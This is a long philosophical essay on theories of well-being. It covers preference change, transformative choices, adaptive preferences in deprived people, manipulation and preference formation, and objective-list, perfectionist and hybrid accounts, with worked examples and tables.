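She suspects that the diagonal is appealing because people often have no real attitude to what happens at other times. A young woman who loves grapes may not care whether she eats grapes at eighty, when she will dislike them. That seems right about grapes, but Rupina did care about how her life would end. Moreno's distinction implies that Rupina's earlier wish affects how good her last years are for her, but not how well off she is during them.

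### Choices that change what you want

The skydiver's desires changed whatever he did, but some choices themselves change what a person wants. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) imagines someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish she were single. If she stays single, her standards will be lower and she will wish she were married. In the table, positive numbers mean she favours a life, negative numbers mean she disfavours it, and 0 means she is neutral.

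| | Her attitude to being married | Her attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Her preferences can't settle which life is better for her, because whichever she leads, she will prefer the other. This may look like a problem only for cases in which preferences reverse. But Bykvist shows that two principles most desire theorists accept can contradict each other even when the preference stays the same:

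- **Good:** a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
- **Better:** if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, it is better for her.

We can adapt the marriage story to fit his numbers. Suppose marrying would leave her lukewarm about being married, but she would dislike the idea of being single again.

| | Her attitude to being married | Her attitude to being single |
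|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 0 | −2 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

1. If she marries, she will be neutral about her life, so by Good, married life is not good for her.
2. If she stays single, she will favour her life, so by Good, single life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is.
4. So married life is not better for her.
5. But she prefers married life whichever life she leads, since 0 is more than −2 and 8 is more than 6.
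6. So by Better, married life is better for her, which contradicts step 4.

Bykvist keeps Good and gives up Better. He argues that how good a life is for a person doesn't depend on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. The 8 is only how the woman feels about the marriage while she is single, and she would feel little about it if she were married. In the original version of the story, this means she should stay single, since she would like her single life and dislike her married one.

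An informed-desire theorist might reply that the single woman would stop favouring marriage if she knew how she would feel once married. Bykvist thinks this reply works only if she wants to be married on the condition that she will still want it then. If she favours marriage because she thinks it sacred, learning that she would come to dislike it needn't change her mind. Similarly, someone who wants to be honest in future wants this even if he will have stopped caring about honesty.

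Giving up Better seems an acceptable loss, but Bykvist's solution is less simple when a person would like both lives. He also describes a philosopher who can either teach at Oxford or become a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who will prefer whichever life he chooses. If he would favour both, the choice depends on whether the fiddler would favour his life more strongly than the Oxford philosopher would favour his. The contradiction above doesn't require this kind of comparison between possible selves.

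### Preferring to keep your preferences

If we judge each life by what the person would feel while leading it, we seem to recommend that people become whoever would be most satisfied. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, objects that people also care which preferences they have. He distinguishes *limited* preferences, which are about a person's situation while his tastes and values stay fixed, from *extended* preferences, which are about his situation together with his tastes and values. For example, an artist might think that becoming a rich banker who loved banking would make him better off, or that it would be a disaster.

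Voorhoeve's artist takes the second view. He can go to art school and remain a struggling artist, or go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. He currently scores the best possibility, success as an artist, at 1, and the worst, struggling as an artist with a banker's values, at 0. He scores being a struggling artist who loves art at 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst. He scores being a successful banker who loves banking at only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would score that life at 1.

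Suppose we judge each of the artist's possible lives by the extended preferences he would have in it. Going to business school then takes him from 0.8 to 1, so it counts as an improvement. He disagrees. He wants to go on caring about art, but this measure counts that wish only as a means to having satisfied preferences of some kind. If we judge both lives by his present preferences instead, going to business school takes him from 0.8 to 0.3. But if we still use those preferences once he is a contented banker, we have to say that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, although he would hate the idea.

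Averaging the two also has odd results. If he held an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten, an average weighted by time could imply that he would now benefit from art appreciation classes he thinks are worthless.

Voorhoeve concludes that no measure based on preferences can fully respect people's own views of their good. He suggests a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, including whatever helps them keep or develop the values they want to have. His argument is more persuasive about how governments should measure welfare, which is his subject, than about what makes a life good. A theory of well-being doesn't have to agree with the artist at every stage of his life. Voorhoeve stipulates that the artist is thinking of his own interests, but the artist's reason, that a life devoted to art is superior, sounds more like an ideal than a matter of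 self-interest. The move from 0.8 to 1 is an improvement only if the artist's scale and the banker's are comparable.

Not every change of taste causes this problem. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant but prefers steak by the time the day arrives. She wanted the most pleasant dinner all along, so she should have the steak.

### Choosing for your future selves

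In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices can't be rational in the ordinary way. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. To choose rationally in the ordinary way, a person compares how much she would value each outcome.
2. She can't know what being a parent is like for her until she is one, so she can't say how much she would value it.
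3. Becoming a parent may also change what she values, so she would have to decide whether to use her present values or her later ones.
4. So she can't choose rationally in the ordinary way.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) summarizes Paul as concluding that people have no rational basis for decisions that change who they are. But Paul suggests that people can still choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

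If the second premise is true, a person can't know which life would be better for her, but one of them may still be better. Only the third premise raises the question of which preferences determine what is good for her.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of those selves' values. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. Conservation work suits her present values, but police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than conservation work does now.

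Suppose that she used to value self-direction more than she does now, and that her selves score the jobs like this:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self in that job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Police officer | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If she gives her past self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.5 and her future self 0.4, then

Conservation = 0.1 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.8

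Police = 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.2

and she should choose conservation. If she ignores her past self and gives her present self 0.1 and her future self 0.9, conservation scores 8.0 and police work 8.4, so she should join the police.

The answer depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew doesn't think rationality fixes them exactly. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a 2021 post on the Open for Debate blog, he argues that people must give some weight to their future selves, because their present decisions affect those selves. They may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for them. Otherwise they have a lot of leeway, and can favour their present values somewhat.

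*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises the objection that a person's present values may already include how much she cares about what she will want later. If Aneri's present score of 3 for police work already reflects that she would come to like it, giving her future self a separate weight counts that fact twice. To avoid this, Pettigrew would need scores that leave out her concern for what she will want later.

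His proposal is also a rule for making decisions, and it may not tell us what is good for someone. Suppose that Fariya's years of writing poetry made her a better critic. She might then owe her younger self something in return, perhaps publishing the poems, but publishing them could still be bad for her.

### Discovering a good or changing it

Suppose that after twenty years at the piano, Ana thinks hard about what matters to her and comes to want to paint for its own sake instead. She may have discovered that painting was good for her all along, or coming to want it may have made it good for her.

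| Theory | What happened when Ana revised her preference |
|---|---|
| Actual-desire theory | What is good for her changed |
| Informed-desire theory | She made a discovery if her informed self already favoured painting. If thinking changed what her informed self favours, what is good for her changed |
| Objective-list theory | She made a discovery, or a mistake, about what was good for her already |
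| Hybrid theory | She may have discovered that painting is worthwhile, but it became good for her only when she came to want or enjoy it |
| Hedonism | She made a discovery if she would have enjoyed painting anyway. If thinking changed what she enjoys, what is good for her changed |

An actual-desire theorist can allow for another kind of discovery, since Ana may find that she had wanted to paint for years without admitting it. He can also say, when she is twenty, that painting at forty-five will be good for her, but this will be true only because she will want to paint by then. An informed-desire theorist can't assume that every revision is a discovery either. As Bykvist points out, what someone would want if informed depends on her psychological make-up, which may change when she thinks hard about her life.

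The theories also differ about Ana's years at the piano. If her good changed, those years may have been just as good for her as she thought. If she discovered that painting had been better for her all along, she spent those years on the wrong thing, even if she loved playing.

Some real changes of mind look more like discoveries than others. Hawkins recalls Railton's example of Beth, a happy accountant who wants above all to be a writer, becomes one, and learns that she isn't cut out for it. Most people would say Beth had been wrong about what would be good for her. An actual-desire theorist can explain much of this, since on his theory writing stops benefiting her when she stops wanting it. But he has to say that it did her some good while she still wanted it.

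Fariya's case looks more like a change, since nothing suggests that she was wrong to want to publish her poems when she was a poet. An objective-list theorist who counts publishing good poetry as an achievement has to explain why it would no longer be good for her in itself once she stopped caring about it. An informed-desire theorist can treat Beth's case as a discovery and Fariya's as a change, but only if the young Fariya would still have wanted to be a poet after learning everything about both careers.

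## Does it matter how a preference was formed?

Fariya stopped wanting to publish her poems because she had decided to do something else. Other people stop wanting things because they can't have them, or start wanting things because somebody has manipulated them. It is natural to suspect that these people benefit less from getting what they want.

The actual-desire theory gives no grounds for this suspicion, because it counts desires regardless of where they came from. The suspicion makes better sense on the evidential reading, where wants are only signs of a person's good. A rash is poor evidence of measles in someone who has just walked through nettles. Similarly, a want is poor evidence of what is good for someone if poverty or a hypnotist would have produced it whether or not its object was good for them.

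### The fox and the brick kiln

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as his model of an *adaptive preference*, one that a person has only because their options are narrow. In *Sour grapes* (2010), an essay first published in 1982, he asks why the satisfaction of wants should be the criterion of justice if people adjust their wants to what they can get. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian who judges by the fox's wants has to conclude that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him.

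The fox may have a false belief about the grapes, which an informed-desire theorist can correct. But perhaps his taste has changed, so that grapes as sweet as before no longer appeal to him. Then he has the facts right, and telling him more about grapes may not bring the want back.

Elster's fox adapts without meaning to. Elster prefers *character planning*, in which a person deliberately trains herself out of a want she can't satisfy, because she then acts autonomously.

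Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. He thought that people who have lived for years with very little, such as landless labourers and dominated housewives, learn to want only what they have some chance of getting. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were a notably deprived group, but hardly any of them described their health as poor or indifferent, while nearly half of the widowers did. The survey was about health rather than wants, so it is indirect evidence at best.

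Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln in India where women earned less than men for heavier work. Jayamma didn't complain or waste time wishing for something else. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Nussbaum also met malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to protest.

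The objection to the actual-desire theory goes roughly like this:

1. According to the theory, a person is well off to the extent that she gets what she wants for its own sake.
2. Deprived people often stop wanting what they can't have and come to want what they do have.
3. So the theory implies that some badly deprived people are well off.
4. They are not well off.
5. So the theory is false.

Hedonism faces a similar objection if people can learn to be cheerful about very little. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats adaptation as a problem for both kinds of theory.

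A summative theorist can resist the step to 3. Vasanti presumably wanted each beating to stop, and a malnourished woman wants not to be hungry. These strong desires go unsatisfied again and again, so the sum can be very low even for a woman who has given up wanting a different life. But this reply covers only deprivation that hurts. It doesn't cover a woman who never learned to read and doesn't mind, because she has no frustrated desire to include in the sum.

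### Did the women prefer the lives they had?

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, rejects the second premise for most of these cases. She thinks that Nussbaum confuses not yearning for something with not preferring it. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information, and someone can have it without any craving. Baber ranks Jayamma's options like this, from best to worst:

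1. A better job, with no frustration
2. Her present job, with no frustration
3. Her present job, with frustration

Jayamma can't get a better job, so she avoids frustration by not dwelling on what she lacks. She is doing as well as she can, but she would take a better job if somebody offered her one, so she would be better off with it.

Vasanti had a similar reason to stay. She preferred occasional beatings to living on the street, and thought those were her only options. When her own family unexpectedly took her back, she left. Baber thinks the women in Andhra Pradesh had always preferred clean water, and that the programme taught them they might get it.

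This is convincing about wages and water. It's hard to imagine Jayamma turning down a rise because she had come to like being underpaid. But the fact that people take better options when they become available is weaker evidence than Baber suggests, because Elster's account also predicts it. Elster's fox jumps for the grapes once he can reach them. Elster thinks the fox's desire went away and came back, while Baber thinks the fox preferred grapes throughout and was deceiving himself.

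The same difficulty affects Baber's reading of surveys about wife-beating. The share of women who accepted it fell from 44 to 21 percent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39 to 10 percent in Benin over a similar period. Baber suggests that many of the women who accepted it had been reporting the local code of conduct, and that they came to distinguish the code from what is right as they learned how people live elsewhere. That may be so, but learning about other ways of life could also have changed what they wanted.

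Not every desire theorist can use Baber's defence, either. She appeals to informed preferences, counting what people would choose if they were informed, so she faces the difficulties that full information brings. Heathwood's version of the actual-desire theory counts only what a person finds appealing. If Jayamma no longer finds the thought of a better job appealing, his theory can't count the job as something she wants now, though it can count the satisfaction she would get from it once she had it.

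### When the want really has changed

Baber accepts that some preferences do adapt, and gives the example of the hostages in the 1973 Stockholm bank robbery. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the Swedish prime minister to let her leave with the robbers, and later met one of the robbers several times. She said in 2009 that in such a situation "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way." But even this example is somewhat ambiguous, because Ehnmark might have thought she was safer with the robbers than during a police rescue. In that case she was choosing the lesser danger, as Vasanti did.

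Donald Bruckner argues that even people whose wants have changed completely to fit their circumstances need not be badly off, because many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing. People grow up loving the food their families could get, and choose careers from the few open to them. If every preference that depended on limited options were suspect, hardly any would be left. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal to decide which preferences are worth pursuing. If a woman thinks about her preference for village life and endorses it, it gives her a reason to stay, even if she has it only because she could never afford to leave.

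This seems right about food and careers. But a woman who has learned to expect very little may endorse her low expectations too. Bruckner acknowledges that some kinds of reflection are too weak to help, since people can endorse plainly inconsistent preferences. He also thinks requiring full information is too demanding, and he leaves finding the right standard between these extremes to further work. That standard would matter most in the cases that trouble Sen and Nussbaum.

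Rosa Terlazzo's defence separates two points in time. Imagine a girl whose parents won't send her to school. At seven, she could become either a woman who loves her profession or a woman who loves running a household. Suppose the first life would be worth 100 to her and the second 70. By fifty, she has built her life around the household and wants nothing else. Continuing might be worth another 30 to her, while starting to train for a profession she doesn't care about might be worth 10. So it is now better for her to get what she wants, even though it was bad for her to come to want it. Terlazzo argues that both judgements can be true on any of the leading theories of well-being.

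This answers much of the objection. When we think the woman has lost something, we may be thinking of the better life she would have had with an education, not of the satisfaction she gets from her household today. An actual-desire theorist can agree that the educated life would have been better, but only if it would have contained more satisfied desire. If her parents had made her so contented with the household that it was worth 110, the theory would imply that they did her a favour by keeping her out of school.

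A preference that is a good guide to what benefits someone can still be a poor guide to what others owe her. Elster's question was about justice. Even if the woman at fifty is content with a small income, that doesn't entitle her brothers to her share of the inheritance.

### Getting what you want and wanting what you have

Dale Dorsey raises the more general problem that, if only fulfilment matters, it should make no difference whether a person gets what she wants or trains herself to want what she has. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* describes the same choice for preference utilitarians, who want people's attitudes and the world to match and can achieve this by changing either.

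Suppose Ana has a desire of strength 8 for a grand piano but owns only a cheap electronic keyboard. Her frustrated desire counts for −8. If a friend gives her the piano, the desire counts for +8. If a hypnotist instead replaces that desire with an equally strong one to play the keyboard she already has, the new desire also counts for +8, so the formula gives no reason to prefer the gift to the hypnosis.

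Most people would say that the friend has done more for her. Baber can explain this when the adjustment is incomplete. She describes herself as a dieter who has stopped craving cheese but would still eat it if it weren't fattening. She would therefore be better off with a convincing low-calorie Stilton than with her present self-control. But the hypnotist's adjustment is complete, and Ana would now turn the piano down.

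One explanation is that Ana wanted a piano rather than just any fulfilled desire, so the hypnotist gave her nothing she had asked for. That describes what she wanted before the hypnosis, but the skydiver's case suggests that what people used to want doesn't always determine what is good for them later.

Adjusting one's wants is also sometimes the best thing to do. A runner who loses a leg and comes to love the cello has done better than if she had kept longing to run. Unlike Ana, she couldn't get what she originally wanted, so she didn't miss anything better by adjusting. Ana's change would also seem less of a loss if the hypnotist had given her a love of the cello, and a much greater loss if he had made her want to count blades of grass. In all these cases someone ends up wanting what she can have, so the difference seems to lie in what she ends up wanting.

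Dorsey gives a similar answer. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but he argues that if they are, the reason must be something other than their being adaptive. On his own view, a person's well-being depends on what she values, so one reason could be that the new want doesn't fit her values. Ana might want to play the keyboard and still think the sound of a real piano matters more. But if the hypnotist also changed her values, and left them coherent, this explanation no longer applies. Dorsey would then have to accept that she is as well off with the keyboard as she would have been with the piano, or find something wrong with the keyboard that doesn't depend on what she wants or values.

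### Tests for a well-formed preference

Manipulation seems worse than adaptation because another person is responsible for it. Suppose twins love chess equally, one because her grandfather taught her to love it and the other because a chess club paid a hypnotist to make her love it. Twenty years later, both happily spend their evenings playing. The club wronged the second twin, and it may have deprived her of a life she would have liked better. But it is hard to believe that she now benefits less from a good game than her sister does.

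Wayne Sumner would disagree if the hypnosis had left her unable to question her love of chess. In his theory, a person's good depends on how satisfied she is with her life, but her satisfaction counts only if it is informed and *autonomous*. It isn't autonomous if it results from indoctrination, manipulation, or an upbringing that stopped her from examining her values. Desire theorists can apply the same condition to wants.

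This test is attractive partly because it doesn't mention what is good for anyone. Whether a woman passes it doesn't depend on whether she wants to defer to her husband or to be a judge. But every upbringing instils values before a child can assess them, and the standards she later assesses them by also come from that upbringing. We could say that a good upbringing leaves her able to revise those standards too, but few people could revise all of them. If we require only that she can revise the ones that might be harming her, we assume a view about her good. The test also seems too strict for small children, who benefit from getting what they want long before they can examine their values.

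Richard Arneson draws attention to the purpose for which people shape desires. A father who gives his daughter a sticker for every book she finishes isn't appealing to her judgement, yet he may be doing it for her good, and she may end up loving books. This suggests the test that a desire is well formed if having it is good for the person. The test gives sensible results for stickers and hypnotists, but a theory that explains a person's good by her well-formed desires can't use it, because the test already relies on the idea of her good. If "good for her" just means that she will have more fulfilled desires, the test is no longer circular, but then the desire for Parfit's addictive drug counts as well formed.

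Rosati (2006), in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, proposes to learn what well-formed preferences are by studying how good parents help children form them. She thinks good parents aim to raise happy and autonomous people, where "happy" means flourishing, whatever that turns out to involve. They guide a child's preferences without simply choosing them, and their love gives her a sense of her own worth. Rosati distinguishes this from self-esteem, which depends on what a person thinks of her merits. Someone can know she is bad at most things and still take it for granted that she matters. Rosati argues that without a sense of her own worth, a person wouldn't see herself as having reason to do anything for her own sake.

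Rosati doesn't offer this as a definition, and she doubts that a person's good consists merely in satisfying well-formed preferences. As a definition, it would be circular, because identifying good parents requires some idea of what is good for children. But people who disagree about theories of well-being agree about many examples of good and bad parenting, so the examples can still be informative.

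The sense of worth may be the most useful part of her proposal, because one can describe it without deciding which lives are good. If a woman wants to defer to her husband because she thinks she counts for less than he does, her want is suspect in a way it wouldn't be if she simply liked a quiet life. But this test misses some cases, since the monk who has never seen a garden may have a firm sense of his own worth. It is also hard to apply to someone else. Nussbaum thought that Jayamma lacked a sense of herself as a person with rights that others could violate, and Baber objects that Nussbaum never discussed this with her.

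## Are some things good for you whatever you want?

If Ana is better off loving the cello than counting blades of grass, that may be because some things are good for people whether or not they want them. *Objective-list theorists* think so, and their lists usually include things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement.

### Which things, and why those?

Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, distinguishes *enumerative* theories, which list the things that are good for people, from *explanatory* theories, which explain why they are good. The Ten Commandments, for example, enumerate wrong acts, while the theory that acts are wrong because God forbids them explains their wrongness. The desire theory is explanatory, since anything can be good for someone who wants it. Objective lists are enumerative, and so is hedonism, which Fletcher regards as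 a list with one item. He imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of angering his deity. Hedonism implies that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him whether or not he wants it, just as a longer list would imply for each of its items.

Philosophers can agree on a list of things that are good for people and disagree about why they are good. James Griffin drew up such a list while defending a form of the informed-desire theory. The legal philosopher John Finnis thought that the goods on his list were basic and that people grasp their value directly. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin 2025, *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*) defends the objective-list theory.

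| Author | What is good for people in itself |
|---|---|
| Finnis (1980) | Life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (thinking well about how to live), religion |
| Griffin (1986) | Accomplishment, autonomy and other basics of a human existence, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships |
| Fletcher | Achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect, virtue |
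| Reichlin | Friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy, health |

Only close relationships appear on all four lists. Fletcher leaves out knowledge and Finnis leaves out achievement, though Reichlin thinks both are on every list. Fletcher suspects that when knowledge seems to benefit people, the benefit really comes from reaching an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, so listing knowledge as well would count the same benefit twice. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list because it seldom satisfies people for long. He leaves out virtue because good people too often end up unhappy. That is a strange reason for an objective-list theorist to give, since if virtue is good for people in itself, it benefits them even when it doesn't make them happy.

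The lists also give less guidance than the desire theory's formula, which weighs each want by its strength. Fletcher leaves open how much each item contributes. If Ana could take a job abroad that would bring her more achievement but less friendship, she couldn't work out from his list whether she would be better off.

### Is the list arbitrary?

Critics complain that a list of goods with nothing in common looks arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every explanation stops somewhere. Hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for a person, nor can desire theorists about why satisfying a person's desires is. That's fair, but a list of six goods leaves six claims unexplained, while hedonism leaves only one.

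Fletcher proposes checking the list by imagining two people who have the same amounts of everything on it, then giving one of them more freedom. If her life now seems better for her than the other's, freedom may belong on the list. To check an item already on the list, we imagine two people who differ only in how much of it they have. If they seem equally well off, it may not belong there. Fletcher warns that these results are provisional, because we may be responding to what freedom brings about and not to freedom itself. People who disagree about the list will probably also disagree about the results.

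*Perfectionism* offers a deeper explanation, which is that things are good for people because they develop human nature. On this view, knowledge is good for humans because they are reasoning animals, and friendship is good for them because they are social animals. Aristotle similarly argued that a being's good lies in performing its characteristic activity well, which for humans means exercising reason in accordance with the virtues. Sobel (1997), in *On the Subjectivity of Welfare*, points out that perfectionism can also explain what makes Ana's good *hers* without mentioning her attitudes, because the nature being perfected is hers.

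Crisp objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Aristotle seems to confuse being a good example of a human being with having the life that is best for you. A virtuous woman may be a fine example of a human being, but that doesn't settle whether virtue is best for her. Wayne Sumner similarly argued that someone could sensibly wonder, at the end of her life, whether it would have gone better for her if she had cared less about perfection. Sobel replies that she could equally wonder whether it would have gone better if she had spent less time pandering to her desires, so the question counts no more against perfectionism than against its rivals. A harder problem is deciding which parts of human nature matter. People are naturally good at deceiving one another and bearing grudges. If a perfectionist leaves these capacities out because developing them isn't good for people, he is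 assuming what he set out to explain.

Reichlin tries to do without a theory of human perfection. He thinks that the goods on his list are all *desirable*, which means that they meet five conditions:

1. Most people want the thing most of the time.
2. Most people who have it welcome it, even if they didn't want it beforehand.
3. The satisfaction it brings is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
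5. People miss it deeply when they lose it.

Revenge fails the third condition because the satisfaction soon fades. Health meets all five, though healthy people rarely think about it. Reichlin treats people's wants only as evidence that something is good, and he expects this evidence to be misleading sometimes.

The conditions seem better suited to recognizing goods than to explaining them. Reichlin explains why friendship satisfies people by saying that they are social animals, which is close to the perfectionist's answer. The conditions also don't clearly exclude things that are good only as means. Most people want a steady income, welcome it, stay glad of it, take it for granted and miss it badly when it stops. Reichlin argues that health is good in itself because it meets the conditions, but if a steady income meets them too, then meeting them doesn't show that something is good in itself.

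### The mathematician who counts grass

The best-known argument for objective lists is based on an example from John Rawls. In Crisp's version, a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows all about her options and develops an overriding desire to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If her good consists in getting what she wants, then counting grass all her life would be about the best life she could have, which many people find unbelievable.

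Heathwood warns informed-desire theorists not to avoid this result by stipulating that an informed person would want worthwhile things, because that would make their view an objective-list theory in disguise.

Desire theorists can accept that the life is good for her, as Rawls did. Heathwood points out that they needn't call it admirable, excellent or useful. She is doing just what she wants to do, and she likes it. Opponents sometimes ask whether we would want such a life for someone we love. Most parents would be dismayed, but they also want their children to be admirable, and would probably suspect that their daughter was ill or would soon be bored.

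A comparison removes some of these distractions. Suppose the mathematician could live either of two lives, with equally strong desires, equally well satisfied, and equal happiness. She proves deep theorems in one and counts grass in the other, and no one else learns what she found in either. The desire theory implies that these lives are equally good for her. That is harder to believe than the claim that counting grass does her some good, so the comparison supports objective list theories better than Rawls's original example does.

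Heathwood also cites Thomas Nagel's case of an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. A carer satisfies the few desires he has left. Nagel thought that most people would see this as a severe misfortune for the man himself. A summative theorist can agree, because the man would have satisfied many more desires without the injury. The case would be a problem for her only if his infantile desires were so strong that satisfying them made up for everything he had lost.

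### Do we want things because we think them good?

Crisp's main argument against desire theories develops Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion. It can be set out like this:

1. People want to do things such as writing a great novel because they think these things are good independently of being wanted.
2. If satisfying a desire were what made them good, people would have this backwards.
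3. People probably don't have it backwards.
4. So satisfying a desire is not what makes these things good.

The first premise describes many people accurately. A novelist who struggled with a book for ten years would find it odd to hear that the book was worth writing because she wanted to write it.

A desire theorist can answer that the novelist's opinion isn't about her own well-being. She may want to write the book because she thinks it would be beautiful or true, without asking whether writing it would be good *for her*. The desire theory is only about what benefits her, so it allows that a novel can be good as a novel whatever anyone wants. It also allows her to benefit from writing the book without having her own benefit in mind, just as someone who plays tennis only to win may get fit.

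This answer works for people who never consider their own good, but some do. A man might take up painting because he thinks it would be good for him in itself. According to the desire theory, painting is good for him because he wants to do it, not the other way around. If he stopped wanting to paint once he accepted this, the theory would imply that painting no longer benefited him.

The first premise is also less plausible for simpler desires. A baby wants milk without having any opinion of it, and an adult who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla doesn't usually think chocolate is the better flavour independently of anyone's tastes. Sobel thinks a sensible objectivist would let people's preferences settle matters of taste, but hold that other things, such as living in a seriously unequal relationship, can be bad for someone whatever she thinks of them. Crisp's argument therefore gives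 some support to objective goods, but it doesn't show that wants never make anything good.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Heathwood tells a story about Henry, who reads a philosophy book that recommends knowledge as one of the basic goods of life. Hoping for a good life, Henry studies an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. But the knowledge has no practical use, he doesn't care that he has it, and he never will. If knowledge is good for people whatever their attitudes, he has benefited, but it's hard to see how.

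Internalists about well-being tie a person's good to what would appeal to her, because they doubt that something could be good for her if it left her cold. Fletcher tries to meet this worry by listing only goods that already involve the person's positive attitudes. Nobody can have a friend without feeling some affection, or achieve anything without having aimed at it. Happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue also involve such attitudes, so nobody could have everything on his list and be indifferent to it all. By contrast, if a list consisted of living in a certain kind of community and performing a certain social role, someone could have both and loathe them. Fletcher thinks that his list also explains why well-being and satisfied desire so often go together, without implying that Parfit benefits from the recovery of a stranger he hoped would get well.

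Henry may be a problem for Fletcher even though Fletcher doesn't list knowledge. Henry set out to learn about insects and succeeded. If success in one's aims is enough for achievement, and achievement is on the list, Henry has benefited. Fletcher could say that an achievement benefits someone only if they still care about the aim, or wanted it for its own sake. The benefit would then depend on the person's attitude to the good.

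His reply also covers only attitudes that are *part* of a good, and someone can have these without any favourable attitude *towards* the good. Reichlin notes that a man who drifts into a friendship he never wanted may come to wish his friend well. Woodard, in *Hybrid Theories*, makes a similar point about someone who is happy but doesn't value happiness.

Richard Arneson, who moved from a preference theory to an objective list in the late 1990s, thinks such people benefit anyway. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) recounts his example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but thinks it is worthless because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson sees no reason why her bad theory should cancel the benefit. In a second version, Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back, but she neither endorses the relationship nor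 wants it, because she has adopted a Stoic philosophy on which attachments make life worse. Arneson thinks the relationship is still good for her. Reichlin doubts that the second story is possible, because Samantha couldn't really be deeply in love without endorsing the relationship in some way.

Samantha is a more convincing example than Henry, but perhaps only because it is hard to imagine her story without a favourable attitude in it. We naturally picture her absorbed in writing the poem, or glad when her lover comes home.

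Reichlin answers that most reasonable people who don't want the goods on his list would come to value them after experiencing them. Shy people who don't want friends often find that friendship makes their lives better. He admits that a few people will remain unmoved, and claims only that this doesn't stop the goods from being good. His prediction is plausible about friendship, but Henry has already had the experience, and an informed-desire theorist could make the same prediction about the shy. Alwood says in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory has to allow that people can be alienated from their own good. The informed-desire theory allows this if it implies that caviar would be good for someone who dislikes it.

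### Does the theory justify paternalism?

Even if other people can know better than Ana what is good for her, it doesn't follow that they are entitled to make her pursue it. Crisp says that no theory of well-being has direct moral implications. Someone can hold an elitist view of what makes lives go well and still think that nobody should interfere with how other people live. The list may also include autonomy, in which case forcing people to do what is good for them deprives them of something good.

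Arneson goes further than most objective-list theorists by accepting that the state may in principle restrict people's freedom for their own good, even when they choose with full information. For example, a driver may know exactly how dangerous it is to drive without a seatbelt and still unreasonably choose to do it. He also argues from fairness. People who are bad at making choices tend to have worse lives, often because of their genes or upbringing, and they gain most from sensible restrictions. He therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is an ideology that suits people who choose well.

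In practice, Arneson wants the state to hold back for three reasons: autonomy is an important part of well-being, laws are too blunt to fit individual cases, and singling out bad choosers would stigmatize them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* objects to the first reason. Arneson defines autonomy as pursuing and achieving goals that one has adopted after reflective scrutiny. If autonomy in this sense is important enough to limit what the state may do, people's own attitudes seem to matter to their good in a way he had denied. The article proposes instead that something on the list benefits a person only if she would not rationally reject it after reflection.

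The objection seems weaker than the proposal. As Fletcher's list shows, one good on a list can consist partly of a person's attitudes without all the others depending on those attitudes. The proposal gives sensible results for Samantha's poem, since she rejects it because of a theory that wouldn't survive reflection. But Henry is merely indifferent to his knowledge of insects and has no reason to reject it, so the proposal still seems to imply that he benefits from it.

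### Wanting what is worth wanting

*Hybrid theories* combine what is attractive in both views. Parfit suggested one in a 1984 passage that Hurka quotes in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019). Perhaps what is good for people is to have things such as knowledge, love or the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. Having these things without wanting them would be worth little, and so would pleasure in many other things. If so, hedonists and objective-list theorists each "saw only half of the truth".

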